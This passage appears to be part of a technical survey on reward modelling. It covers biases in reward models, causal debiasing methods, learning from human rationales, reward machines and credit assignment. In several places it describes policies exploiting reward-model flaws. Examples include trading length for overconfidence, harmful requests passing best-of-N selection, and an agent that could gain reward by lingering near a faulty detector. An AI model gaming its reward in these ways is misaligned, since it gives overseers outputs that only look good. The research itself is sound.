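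| Accuracy on new UltraFeedback comparisons | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench where the right answer is at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |
| Accuracy on reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| Policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 52.4% | 56.2% | 59.9% |
| Harmful requests that succeed, best of 32 answers | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

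ReWordBench repeats RewardBench comparisons after changes that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as paraphrases and extra spaces. Testing on new comparisons from UltraFeedback would have shown no advantage for Crome, much as Tien and colleagues found with simulated robots. Crome beat RRM on 21 of reWordBench's 23 kinds of change, but did 31 points worse when the change appended other code to a program. Its lead also depends on how the reward model works. On RewardBench, Crome led RRM by 5.3 points with models that read both answers together, as in the table, but by 2.0 points with models that score each answer separately.

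For the last row, a policy wrote 32 answers to each request and the reward model picked the best. When choosing between only two answers, about 32% of harmful requests succeeded with each of the three reward models. That share rose with all three as the number of answers increased, but it rose more slowly with Crome.

The oracle's knowledge alone doesn't explain the results, because Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85.0% when Srivastava and colleagues used it directly as the judge on RewardBench. The contribution of the ties is less clear, because adding them to the edited pairs raised Crome's lead over RRM from 3.5 points to 5.4 on RewardBench but lowered it from 9.2 to 8.1 on reWordBench.

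When designers worry about only one feature of an answer, such as its length, they can edit that feature directly. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate versions of an answer with the same content at different lengths, and versions with different content at the same length. If a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, they shorten A to B's length and check the preference again. When more than half of such edits reverse the preference, they attribute the original preference to length and train the model to prefer B to the shortened A. The edits are meant to change only the length, so a second model has to check that they did. The new label also relies on the biased model's preference being sound once the lengths match.

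### Splitting the representation in two

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, in which a language model turns the prompt and answer into a vector h, and an encoder splits the information in h between two smaller vectors. CausalRM computes the reward from the causal part, z_c. The non-causal part, z_n, is supposed to hold everything else. The method uses no edited answers and no list of features.

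Nothing in the data marks which information belongs where, so Yang and colleagues combine several training pressures:

- A preference loss trains z_c to predict which answer people chose.
- A bottleneck penalty discourages z_c from carrying more information than that prediction needs.
- A reconstruction loss requires the two parts together to reproduce h, so the encoder can't simply discard information.
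- An adversary, a small extra network, tries to predict people's choices from z_n alone.

The adversary trains to make its own loss as small as possible. When the resulting gradient passes back into the encoder, its sign flips, so the same step trains the encoder to make the adversary fail. In full, the encoder and the reward predictor minimise

L_pref + λ₁ L_bottleneck(z_c) + λ₂ L_reconstruction + λ₃ L_bottleneck(z_n) − λ₄ L_adversary

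The adversary is meant to keep useful information out of z_n. But if people choose the longer answer 60% of the time, length helps predict their choices, so the adversary pushes length out of z_n too. The encoder can then reduce the reconstruction loss by putting length in z_c, where the reward predictor can use it. The bottleneck works against this, and may keep length out of z_c if length adds little once z_c represents quality. The objective sorts information by whether it predicts the labels, not by whether it is a reason for them.

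Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and Qwen2.5-7B on dialogue, using PPO for the policies. They report more accurate reward models and better policies than their baselines, along with less sensitivity to length and flattery. The method can help in practice, although its objective doesn't guarantee that z_c contains only causes.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* offers a guarantee for a similar split when designers do record the spurious feature. If the data vary enough with that feature, unlimited data are enough to determine the part of the representation that is independent of it. But complete answers tend to be longer, so a representation strictly independent of length would lose some information about completeness.

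### What the designers have to supply

| Method | What designers name in advance | Who or what decides which features are causes | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Nothing | A rule that relevant answers beat irrelevant ones | Training on 2.4 million comparisons instead of 700,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | One measurable spurious feature | The designers | Computing the penalty and tuning its weight |
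| Crome | Nothing, but they need a capable oracle | The oracle, separately for each question | About 20 generated comparisons for each original, before filtering |
| CausalRM | Nothing | Whatever best predicts the labels within the bottleneck | Extra networks and four weights to tune |

Crome costs less than this suggests. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that the oracle's text cost $120, compared with about $300 for the computing needed to train an RRM reward model. RRM still performed worse than Crome when trained on 50% more ordinary comparisons.

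Results from different papers can't be used to rank these methods. RRM raised the policy's length-corrected win rate by 19 points in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but by less than 4 points in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment. Both experiments used Gemma-2-9b-it and AlpacaEval 2, but the policy trained with an ordinary reward model won 33.5% of the time in Liu and colleagues' experiment and 52.4% in Srivastava and colleagues', where training ran for three rounds on fresh answers.

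### Biases that persist in strong reward models

Developers of leading reward models have known about length bias for years, and some curate their data to remove it. To see what remained, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested an older reward model and four recent ones at or near the top of a public ranking (*One Bias After Another*, 2026).

To test for length bias, they compared an incorrect answer to school mathematics problems with two correct versions, a short one averaging 171 words and a padded one averaging 477. An unbiased model should prefer both correct versions to the incorrect answer equally often. The older model favoured the padded version. Several of the newer models more often preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded right one, apparently because efforts to remove the bias towards length had created a bias against it.

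All five reward models preferred confident mistakes to hedged ones. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The models also favoured answers in certain positions in a list. Their scores correlated weakly with how closely an answer matched the style of particular language models, typically at about 0.1 but 0.2 to 0.4 for some.

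To test for flattery, Fein and colleagues took only questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own, and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The older model and one of the recent ones did worst.

Their repair works inside the finished reward model and needs no retraining. For length, they average the model's internal vectors for padded correct answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly represents padding. Before the model computes a score from a vector h, they replace it with

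h − α(p·h)p

With α = 1, this removes the component of h along p. In the older model, the correlation between reward and length on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2. Fein and colleagues count this as no meaningful loss, but they had set the limit for such a loss at five points, roughly the gap between first and fifth place on the benchmark's leaderboard.

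The repair also worked fairly well when the reward models chose the best of 64 answers. It improved the length-corrected win rate on general prompts for four of the five models, and raised average accuracy on mathematics from 62.1% to 62.8%. But a direction that represents a bias can also carry useful information. At full strength, removing a preference for stated confidence raised one model's correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered another's from 0.35 to 0.13.

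None of the directions Fein and colleagues tried removed flattery without also reducing agreement with users who were right or doing damage elsewhere. The reward models represented agreement in much the same way whether the user was right or mistaken. Sensitivity to other models' styles is probably even harder to remove, because style is mixed up with content and depends on the prompt.

### When removing one bias feeds another

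A policy trained on a repaired reward model will still use whatever other features raise its score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on a strong reward model's score minus a penalty for each token. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. Average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty caused none of these shifts.

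They explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models already favour answers that don't hedge. The experiment doesn't show whether overconfidence caused the extra mistakes or whether shorter answers simply left less room for reasoning. It also used a crude penalty on a small model, so the four methods above might not have the same effect.

The paper's theorem is more general. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy has a known best solution, in which

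probability after training ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the drift penalty. Suppose a policy can write a careful 300-token answer worth 3, a careful 100-token answer worth 2, or a confident 100-token guess that the reward model also scores at 2. Let β be 1, and let the designers subtract one point per 100 tokens, so that the scores become 0, 1 and 1.

| Starting policy (long careful / short careful / guess) | Guesses after training, no length penalty | Guesses after training, with length penalty |
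|---|---|---|
| 50% / 45% / 5% | 3% | 7% |
| 50% / 5% / 45% | 24% | 66% |

Both rows have the same reward model and the same repair, so any test of them on a fixed set of answers gives the same result. Yet after the repair, one policy mostly gives short, careful answers and the other mostly guesses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the policy to another bias or removes something valuable, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer in the set.

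Their survey of 30 published repairs found none that reported enough evidence to show that it worked. Twelve showed that policies improved in the end, but not whether other biases had grown. In a retest, one earlier method, which estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend, reduced the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four strong reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original bias, whichever direction that had been. The repair from *One Bias After Another*, also retested, improved results for four of five reward models and worsened them for one.

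Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each repair on at least two different starting policies, using either best-of-N selection or a short training run. The testers should measure correctness, length, confidence and flattery, including the features that the repair didn't target, although they will still miss any side effects they don't measure.

### Invariance and reasons

Even perfect counterfactual invariance would show only what a judgement doesn't depend on. In the warehouse, a reward model could ignore colour, weight and position and still give the maximum score to the large empty box.

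A fixed list of irrelevant features is harder to write for text, because a feature's relevance depends on the question. A table is usually decorative, but it is necessary when the user has asked for one. Agreeing with the user is good if the user is right and bad if the user is wrong. A reward model that had learned why people approve of agreement would treat these two cases differently, which can't be achieved by ignoring agreement altogether or by removing a single direction for it.

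Crome comes closest to supplying reasons, because its oracle generates a separate account of what matters for each question. These accounts are still guesses about what makes an answer good. The people who preferred the longer climate answer may have had other reasons, which the dataset won't include unless they wrote them down.

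## Giving the agent the reason in words or in code

Designers can ask people why they preferred an answer instead of having a model guess. Suppose the comparisons of large red and small blue boxes leave three explanations equally plausible: people value only size, only colour, or both equally. A rater then adds, "because it's larger". Assume that someone who valued only size would always mention size, someone who valued both equally would mention it half the time, and someone who valued only colour never would. The remark then raises the probability that people value only size from 33% to 67%. Five such remarks raise it to 97%.

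This calculation depends on how raters come up with their reasons. If they say "larger" whatever swayed them, the remark carries no information.

Developers of language models also write documents explaining a model's principles and general behaviour, whereas the methods described here tie a reason to a particular reward, choice or rule.

### Predicting the explanation

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) trained simulated agents to find the odd one out among four objects in a room. The objects varied in colour, texture, position and either shape (in a flat grid) or size (in a 3D room). One object was unique in a single respect, such as being the only green one. In every other respect the objects came in pairs, so the agent had to compare all four. The agent earned a reward of 1 for picking the right object.

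During training, a program also produced sentences for the agent to predict. When the agent was next to an object, the sentence described it, as in "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After the agent chose an object, the sentence gave the reason for the reward, as in "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The agent's network had an extra output for text, and training reduced the errors in that text alongside the usual reinforcement learning. Because the agent never received the sentences as input, it needed no explanations once training was finished.

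In a second task, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so all three features predicted the reward perfectly. The sentences mentioned only one of them. At test time, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to look for.

A third task required the agent to experiment. Each episode had four rounds, and the same feature determined the correct choice in all of them. In the first three rounds no object was unique, but the agent had a "magic wand" that could change one object's colour, shape or texture per round. A correct choice earned 1 in these rounds and 10 in the last, where the wand didn't work. To do well, the agent had to use the wand to find out which feature counted. In the harder episodes the objects came in pairs, so the agent had to change one object and then pick its former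 partner.

| Test | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, flat grid | 61.9% | 91.3% |
| Odd one out, 3D room | 29.5% | 92.7% |
| Chose the unique colour | 55.4% | 95.5% (sentences named colour) |
| Chose the unique shape | 24.2% | 87.5% (sentences named shape) |
| Chose the unique texture | 15.4% | 86.2% (sentences named texture) |
| Experiments, easy | 24.0% | 96.9% |
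| Experiments, hard | 24.6% | 90.5% |

Guessing among four objects would score 25%. The agents in the three middle rows all earned reward for the same choices, but their goals differed depending on which feature the sentences named.

Explanations probably helped because the text output and the policy shared most of their network. To produce "uniquely horizontal-striped", the shared layers had to represent texture and compare it across objects, and the policy could then use that information. Agents without explanations relied on the features that were easiest to detect. In the flat grid, they mastered position, partly learned colour, and hardly learned shape or texture. Lampinen and colleagues also found that agents learned to predict the sentences long before they solved the tasks.

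Several controls support this account. Randomly chosen sentences gave no benefit. Sentences that were true of the room but ignored what the agent was doing slowed learning in the basic task and weren't enough for the experiments. Giving the agent explanations as input didn't help, and it did harm when the agent also had to predict them, presumably because it could copy them. Training the agent to reconstruct the whole image didn't replace explanations, even though it supplies far more information. When only position and colour mattered, explanations made no difference.

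Some of the benefit came from naming useful features without giving a reason. In the 3D room, descriptions of the objects worked about as well without explanations of the reward as with them. Agents needed explanations of the reward only in the experiments. The agents knew no language beforehand, so "because" meant nothing to them. In the second task, the sentences about texture were no truer than those about colour, and both worked. A mistaken reason would presumably work too, as long as it fitted the training rewards.

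Lampinen and colleagues mention an earlier study of language tasks that found no improvement from training models to predict explanations. They have since used image-captioning models to supply descriptions that help agents explore. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) uses explanations to help trace rewards back to earlier actions.

Human reasons have been tested on a smaller scale. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road vehicle's routes, with tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path" giving reasons for the preference. Their reward model learned to predict both the choice and the tags. Adding its score to the task reward raised the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision from 67.5% to 77.5%, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect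 of the tags. When they varied the training objective, adding tags worked better than using preferences alone, but an ordinary penalty on large or rapidly changing rewards helped about as much.

### Turning a rationale into a direction

A *rationale* is a statement in words of why one behaviour was judged better than another. Hwang and colleagues use rationales in a method called ReCouPLe:

1. A fixed language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the rationale into a vector ψ.
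2. A trainable encoder turns a stretch of the robot's behaviour into a vector φ. The reward is φ·θ.
3. The method splits φ into a part along the rationale's direction, φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ)ψ, and the remainder, φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.
4. Multiplying each part by θ splits the reward into r∥, which the rationale explains, and r⊥, which it doesn't.
5. Training makes r∥ alone predict the person's choice by the Bradley-Terry formula. It also penalises the squared difference in r⊥ between the two behaviours, and a further term stops r∥ from taking over the whole reward.

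Suppose ψ is (1, 0) and θ is (1, 1), so r∥ is the first number in φ and r⊥ is the second. Early in training, the encoder sets the first number to 1 for a large box and the second to 3 for a red box.

| Box picked | φ early in training | Reward | φ after training | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | (1, 3) | 4 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| Small blue | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Large blue | (1, 0) | 1 | (4, 2) | 6 |
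| Small red | (0, 3) | 3 | (0, 2) | 2 |

The early encoder would already have a low loss under ordinary preference training, because it gives the large red box a 98% chance of beating the small blue one. But it gives a large blue box only a 12% chance against a small red one. ReCouPLe's losses reveal this problem, because r∥ predicts the training choice with only 73% confidence and the difference in r⊥ incurs a penalty of 9. Training widens the gap in r∥ and closes the gap in r⊥. The 2 that remains in every row represents something the behaviours share, such as a firm grip.

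The example assumes that the encoder has begun to record size along the rationale's direction, but a single task doesn't guarantee this. The language model's vector for "larger" has no built-in connection to the robot's observations. If the large box is always red, the encoder could record redness along that direction instead and still satisfy every loss.

Training on several tasks at once makes this harder. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, the larger cube was red when the robot had to pick it up and blue when it had to place it in a bin. The rationale for both tasks was "the cube is larger". If the shared direction encoded redness, it would favour the wrong cube in one of the tasks. The encoder might still get round this by recognising the task from the robot's movements.

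Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model ranked a new pair correctly. The table shows their results averaged over the tasks. The middle method trains the preferred behaviour to score higher along ψ, but still lets the rest of φ influence the preference.

| Robot's input and number of tasks | Preferences only | Rationale as an extra target | ReCouPLe |
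|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes, colours and positions, 2 tasks | 71% | 71% | 88% |
| Sizes, colours and positions, 4 tasks | 86% | 85% | 88% |
| Camera images, 2 tasks | 42% | 55% | 85% |
| Camera images, 4 tasks | 71% | 89% | 99% |

With four tasks and no camera images, rationales added very little, perhaps because the preferred colour already varied between tasks. They helped most with images. Much of the benefit comes from the penalty on r⊥. Without it, accuracy on swapped colours in the first setting fell to 73%, while accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at 98%.

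A reward model trained on three other manipulation tasks was also tested on a new one, picking up a puck and placing it on a goal. It ranked 66% of new pairs correctly, compared with 55% for a model trained on preferences alone. That is a modest result, since guessing gets 50%, but policies trained on the first model's scores also did better.

ReCouPLe worked well with varied and missing rationales. Replacing the single sentence with 16 paraphrases, such as "smaller cube is not picked", raised accuracy on the picking task from 82% to 87%. With rationales for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy was 78%, compared with 54% for a reward model trained on that task's preferences alone. Hwang and colleagues didn't test wrong rationales. A program generated every preference and rationale, and they acknowledge that real rationales may be noisy or expensive to collect.

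### Reward functions the agent can read

An engineer who writes a reward function knows its structure, but the agent usually receives only the resulting numbers. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) proposes showing the agent the structure. A *reward machine* is a small diagram of stages, with rules for moving between them and for giving reward. Detectors pick up the events that trigger these rules, such as the agent reaching a coffee machine.

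For a robot that has to bring coffee to an office, the machine has two working stages:

- **Waiting for coffee.** Reaching the coffee machine moves the robot to the next stage. Reaching the office does nothing.
- **Carrying coffee.** Reaching the office earns 1 and ends the task.

The robot gets a reward for entering the office only if it has coffee, so it chooses its actions based on both its position and its current stage.

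An agent that knows the machine can also learn from things that didn't happen. If it walks into the office without coffee, it can look up what the same step would have earned in the other stage and learn from both versions. In the table, every step starts with an estimated value of 0, and each update moves the estimate halfway to the new evidence.

| Stage | Reward for stepping into the office | What happens next | New estimated value of the step |
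|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for coffee (what happened) | 0 | Still waiting | 0 |
| Carrying coffee (worked out from the machine) | 1 | Task complete | 0.5 |

By the time the robot finds coffee, it has already begun to learn the way to the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a standard learning algorithm for small environments still converges to an optimal policy with these extra examples. The method assumes that the stage doesn't affect how the robot moves, so if a heavy load slowed the robot down, the load would have to appear in its ordinary observations.

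In one test, a simulated cheetah had to run back and forth between two points. Agents that reused experience averaged nine laps by the end of training, while the same algorithm without reuse did no better than random after 30 million steps. Reuse helped much less when the only large reward came after a long chain of stages, because most of the added examples still earned no reward. Reward machines also can't represent every rule. For example, a machine with a fixed number of stages can't keep an unlimited count of how often something has happened.

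Engineers don't have to write the reward machine by hand. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), an agent learns it from detectors that make mistakes. Suppose 2 of a building's 108 squares have coffee and the coffee detector is right 99% of the time. When it reports coffee, the chance that coffee is there is only 65%, because the other 106 squares produce many false reports. The agent therefore keeps a probability for each stage of the task.

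To learn the machine, the method generates several possible event histories from each uncertain record. A search program then looks for a small machine that accepts the successful histories and rejects the failed ones, and it may ignore unlikely histories to keep the machine simple. The method assumes that the agent always knows whether it has succeeded, failed or not yet finished.

With one noisy detector, the method matched a handwritten machine on the coffee task even at 80% reliability, though it took longer to train. An earlier method that treated its detectors' readings as correct did much worse once they made mistakes. Parac and colleagues varied how many places the agent had to visit in a set order. At 80% reliability, performance was high for up to three places, started to fall at four and dropped sharply at five, because longer tasks leave fewer error-free successes to learn from.

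The agent can also count the same evidence more than once. If it stays beside the coffee machine while the detector keeps reporting coffee, its confidence that it has coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then 96%, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect from this, but an agent rewarded for the progress it believes it has made could in principle earn reward by waiting near a faulty detector.

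A learned machine can also leave out part of the reason. If the only route to the office passes the coffee machine, every successful robot has collected coffee, and the simplest learned machine that fits the data rewards only reaching the office. If someone opens a second door, the robot can arrive without coffee and still be rewarded. This is the same problem as with the large red box. A handwritten machine avoids it only if its author includes the coffee requirement.

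### Keeping reasons apart from the reward

A reward machine still outputs a numerical reward. In *Causal Anticipation for Reason-Based AI Alignment*, Muskalla (2025) objects that training on human feedback mixes practical goals and moral requirements in a single reward signal. He proposes a *causal normative model*, which adds rules of the form "this fact is a reason for that action" to a causal graph.

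In his example, a weakened dam may burst and flood a village. The designers supply one rule, that villagers in danger are a reason to rescue them. An agent rewarded only for each rescue would have no incentive to repair the dam, since repairing it would remove the need for rescues. Muskalla's method derives a second rule, that the weakness is a reason to reinforce the dam, from three conditions:

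- The weakness actually causes the danger. In the model, removing the weakness removes the danger.
- Reinforcing the dam would prevent the danger.
- The original action, rescuing people, aims to end the danger.

The third condition rules out some absurd conclusions. For example, children near a road are a reason for a car to slow down, but slowing down isn't meant to make the children leave, so the car gets no reason to keep children away from roads.

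Muskalla admits that the third condition is imprecise, and his formal version checks only whether the action ends the situation, which can give the wrong result. For example, a customer's presence in a shop is a reason to serve them, and the customer leaves once served. An open door helped let the customer in, and locking it would have kept them out. The formal test would therefore treat the open door as a reason to lock it, even though the purpose of serving customers is not to make them leave.

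No experiments have tested the proposal. It needs a correct causal model without uncertainty, and Muskalla leaves open how to combine derived reasons with other reasons that outweigh them. Its advantage is that people could inspect a derived rule before an agent acts on it.

### How far to trust a stated reason

A person who gives a reason for a preference may not have had a firm preference to explain. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses often represent no genuine preference. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a large effort to collect and clean preference data, reports many pairs that even trained annotators couldn't judge confidently. Its reward models tended to learn spurious features such as formatting when the data mixed opposite preferences. Writing down what should count before judging a pair improved language models' labels and helped the developers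 avoid such conflicts. A standard written in advance can guide a choice that a later reason might only justify.

An inaccurate explanation of a choice isn't always harmful. Suppose a rater prefers a long answer because of its length but says it is more accurate. If it is more accurate, training on the stated reason may produce a better reward model than training on the real reason. But if it is less accurate, ReCouPLe's loss would train the model to rate it higher for accuracy than the other answer.

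*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) measures whether the reasons reward models give match the reasons people give, using a language model to do the matching. The measure is fairly stable, since it ranked reward models similarly on two benchmarks with different subjects and annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85). But a match doesn't show that the reason influenced either the person's choice or the model's score.

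True reasons can still be incomplete. Someone who prefers a large box carried carefully to a small one dropped on the floor might say only "it's larger". ReCouPLe's equality penalty would then train the reward model to give careful and careless handling the same score. Hwang and colleagues designed a looser variant for such cases, in which the stated reason only has to explain more of the preference than everything else does. It did better than the strict version when the data contained several different reasons and a misleading background colour, but worse in most of the tests with coloured cubes. Neither version would learn from "it's larger" that the designers want the box to hold goods, so a large empty box would still score well.

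The agent must also be able to detect what the reason refers to. Giving the feeding robot's reward model the reason "it spilled the food" would have helped little, because the model couldn't observe the food. A reward model for text has the same problem when a rater writes "this answer is correct" about a fact the model hasn't learned. It can still learn to predict the rater's words, but only from features it can detect, such as a confident tone.

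## Tracing a reward back to the actions that earned it

A comment such as "it's larger" explains a single choice, but many agents take hundreds of actions before they get any reward, and nobody tells them which ones mattered. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a reward.

Standard algorithms score each action by its *discounted return*, which adds up the rewards that follow the action and gives later ones less weight:

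return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

An action's return is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after that, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a robot earns 1 for opening a door. It picked up the key 400 steps before opening the door, and it spun round for no reason 10 steps before opening it. The pickup gets a return of about 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 0.018, while the spin gets about 0.90, roughly fifty times as much.

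Enough experience can correct this, because the robot opens the door just as often when it doesn't spin. But the longer the delay, the more episodes the robot needs to detect the key's contribution.

Reinforcement learning for language models usually doesn't discount future rewards, and GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment and cites a setup where coding agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent fails because of a wrong tool call on its third turn, GRPO penalizes that call and dozens of correct later actions equally.

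### Moving the reward to earlier steps

In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict an episode's total reward at every step, then gave each step the change in that prediction. Suppose the prediction starts at 0.1, rises to 0.6 when the robot picks up the key, and reaches 1 when the door opens. The first step gets 0.1, the pickup gets 0.5, the door gets 0.4, and the robot's wandering gets nothing. They proved that redistributing rewards doesn't change which policies are best if each episode's total stays the same. On 52 Atari games, their method learned faster than a standard algorithm in 32 and slower in 20, and it helped most where rewards came late.

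The prediction can change for reasons other than the agent's action. If the robot turns a corner and finds the door already open, the prediction jumps because of luck. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also warn that prediction errors can create spurious rewards.

*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to written reasoning. It divides the reasoning into segments and credits each one according to how much it raises the model's probability of producing a reference answer and solution. A four-billion-parameter model trained this way beat one trained with GRPO on four of five mathematics benchmarks, scoring 90.8% against 85.0% on the 2024 AIME contest, but needed 1.5 to 2 times as much computing. The credit still doesn't separate sound reasoning from a good hint. If the question is how many divisors 360 has, for example, a remark that numbers like it tend to have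 about two dozen also makes the correct answer, 24, more probable.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, add a causal graph that shows which parts of the state and action influence the reward at each step. They assume that these rewards are hidden and that, after discounting, they add up to the total the agent observes. Their method learns the graph while looking for hidden rewards that fit the totals. One simulated robot's state had 111 numbers, most of them unused, and the learned graph correctly left out the unused ones.

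Zhang and colleagues prove that the hidden rewards and the graph are identifiable under two assumptions. Variables that the graph separates must be statistically independent, and every independence in the data must come from the graph's structure. The second assumption fails if every box is either large and red or small and blue. Once the learner knows a box's colour, its size doesn't help predict the reward, even if size is the true cause.

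### Asking a language model what led to the outcome

These methods have to learn from experience how events lead to rewards. A language model already knows that a sword needs materials. In October 2026, researchers at Spotify and the University of Cambridge used such knowledge in *Explanatory World Models*, which they describe in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*. Despite the name, the system doesn't predict the future:

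1. The agent plays an episode in the usual way.
2. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the experiments, reads the record. For each outcome, it names the earlier events that help to explain it and gives each a weight between 0 and 1.
3. A program moves the reward from the outcome to those events.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the moved rewards.

The program ignores events whose weight is below a threshold. If an outcome holds an amount of reward m, and event c has weight w(c), then

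share of event c = m × w(c) / (sum of the remaining events' weights)

The shares add up to m, so the total reward doesn't change. If the language model has also explained event c, the program can pass c's share on to earlier events by the same rule. The program stops at a chosen depth, when the share becomes very small, or when an event has no earlier cause.

Suppose an agent in Crafter, a survival game where players collect materials and make tools, collects wood, makes a wooden sword and collects stone. It receives a total reward of 4 at the end. The language model gives the three events weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.6. Wood therefore gets 4 × 0.2 / 1.6 = 0.5, the sword gets 1.5 and the stone gets 2.

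Suppose that in a second round the model attributes the sword to wood (weight 0.9) and a crafting table (0.6), and the stone to a pickaxe (0.8) and wood (0.2).

| Event | Reward after one round | Reward after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Collects wood | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.8 |
| Places a crafting table | 0 | 0.6 |
| Makes a wooden sword | 1.5 | 0 |
| Makes a wooden pickaxe | 0 | 1.6 |
| Collects stone | 2.0 | 0 |
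| Total | 4.0 | 4.0 |

These weights are invented, but the researchers show three real episodes with the same achievements and total, in which wood ended up with about 1.6 to 1.8.

An agent can still learn the wrong thing when the total reward is preserved. Most algorithms credit an action only with rewards that arrive after it. In the last column, the agent gets nothing for collecting the stone and would get nothing from that point on if it failed to. Collecting the stone changes only the rewards for earlier actions, so the rewards don't directly reinforce the step that completed the task. RUDDER's preferred version avoids this problem because each prediction uses only what has happened up to that step. The main Crafter experiment used a single round, but even one round can cause the problem if the language model overlooks a decisive late action.

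### Results in games and recommendation

The researchers compared their system with PPO, the standard algorithm, and with LaRe, which uses a language model to design features and then learns from experience how to divide the reward. The recommendation tests used explanations in several ways.

| Test | What the explanations did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter, with all reward at the end | Moved the reward | PPO stayed near random play. The new system scored close to LaRe in 150-step episodes and about twice as high in 1,000-step ones. |
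| WordCraft, a game of combining items | Moved the reward | All methods solved the easier version. On the harder one, the new system nearly matched a version given the true recipes, while LaRe barely learned. |
| KuaiRand video data, offline | Weighted the training examples | The best of six prompts raised AUC by 1.99 points over equal weights. LaRe gained most on the ranking measures. |
| KuaiRand, simulated viewers | Supplied a rule blocking repetitive videos | Average total reward was 13.2, compared with 3.8 for a standard algorithm and 15.7 with the simulator's true rule. |
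| A streaming service, offline | Supplied the reward itself | The policy reproduced 3.75 times as many logged recommendations as a model trained only by imitation. |

AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen liked video above a randomly chosen skipped one.

The games provide the clearest evidence for moving rewards to the actions that earned them. The large gain with simulated viewers came from the blocking rule, and the researchers say it shouldn't count as evidence for moving rewards. At the streaming service, the reward was the number of later events that a language model linked to a recommendation. No listener received the new recommendations, so the test counted how often the policy's choice matched what the service had already recommended. Matches that led to further listening rose 3.86-fold, but matches overall rose almost as much, so the share of matches that led to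 further listening barely increased.

Much of the benefit seems to come from what the language model already knows. In a simulation built on film ratings, hiding the film titles lowered the system's score. When the KuaiRand videos had only anonymous identifiers, the system did worse than an agent that received its reward at each step. Crafter and WordCraft both follow common-sense rules about how things are made, so the method may look better on them than it would on other tasks.

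### Testing whether an action caused the reward

One of the six prompts asks the language model whether the outcome would have been less likely without an event, but the model answers from the record without rerunning anything. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) shows how to test this in a simulator. In its example, an agent's first action leads either to a "skill" branch, where its last action decides whether it earns a reward of 1, or to a "luck" branch, where a coin toss decides. If the agent wins on the luck branch, its last action deserves no credit, even though success followed it in the record.

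One method replaces some of the recorded actions with actions from a baseline policy and simulates the result. It reuses the recorded random events wherever the agent reaches the same state and takes the same action as in the recording. An action's credit is its average effect across different combinations of replaced actions.

When noise in the rewards was three times as large as the reward for skill, this method succeeded more often than ten others. Without noise, several of the others matched or beat it. Each simulated episode takes about as much computation as a real one, and in a second task the method used 16 simulations per episode. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it needed fewer episodes there but didn't reduce the total amount of simulation.

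The credit each step receives depends on the baseline the agent is compared with. In a small world with a key and a locked door, comparing the agent with random behaviour gave nearly equal credit to all 13 steps. When the baseline was an agent that could already walk towards the goal, the steps after the door received almost no credit.

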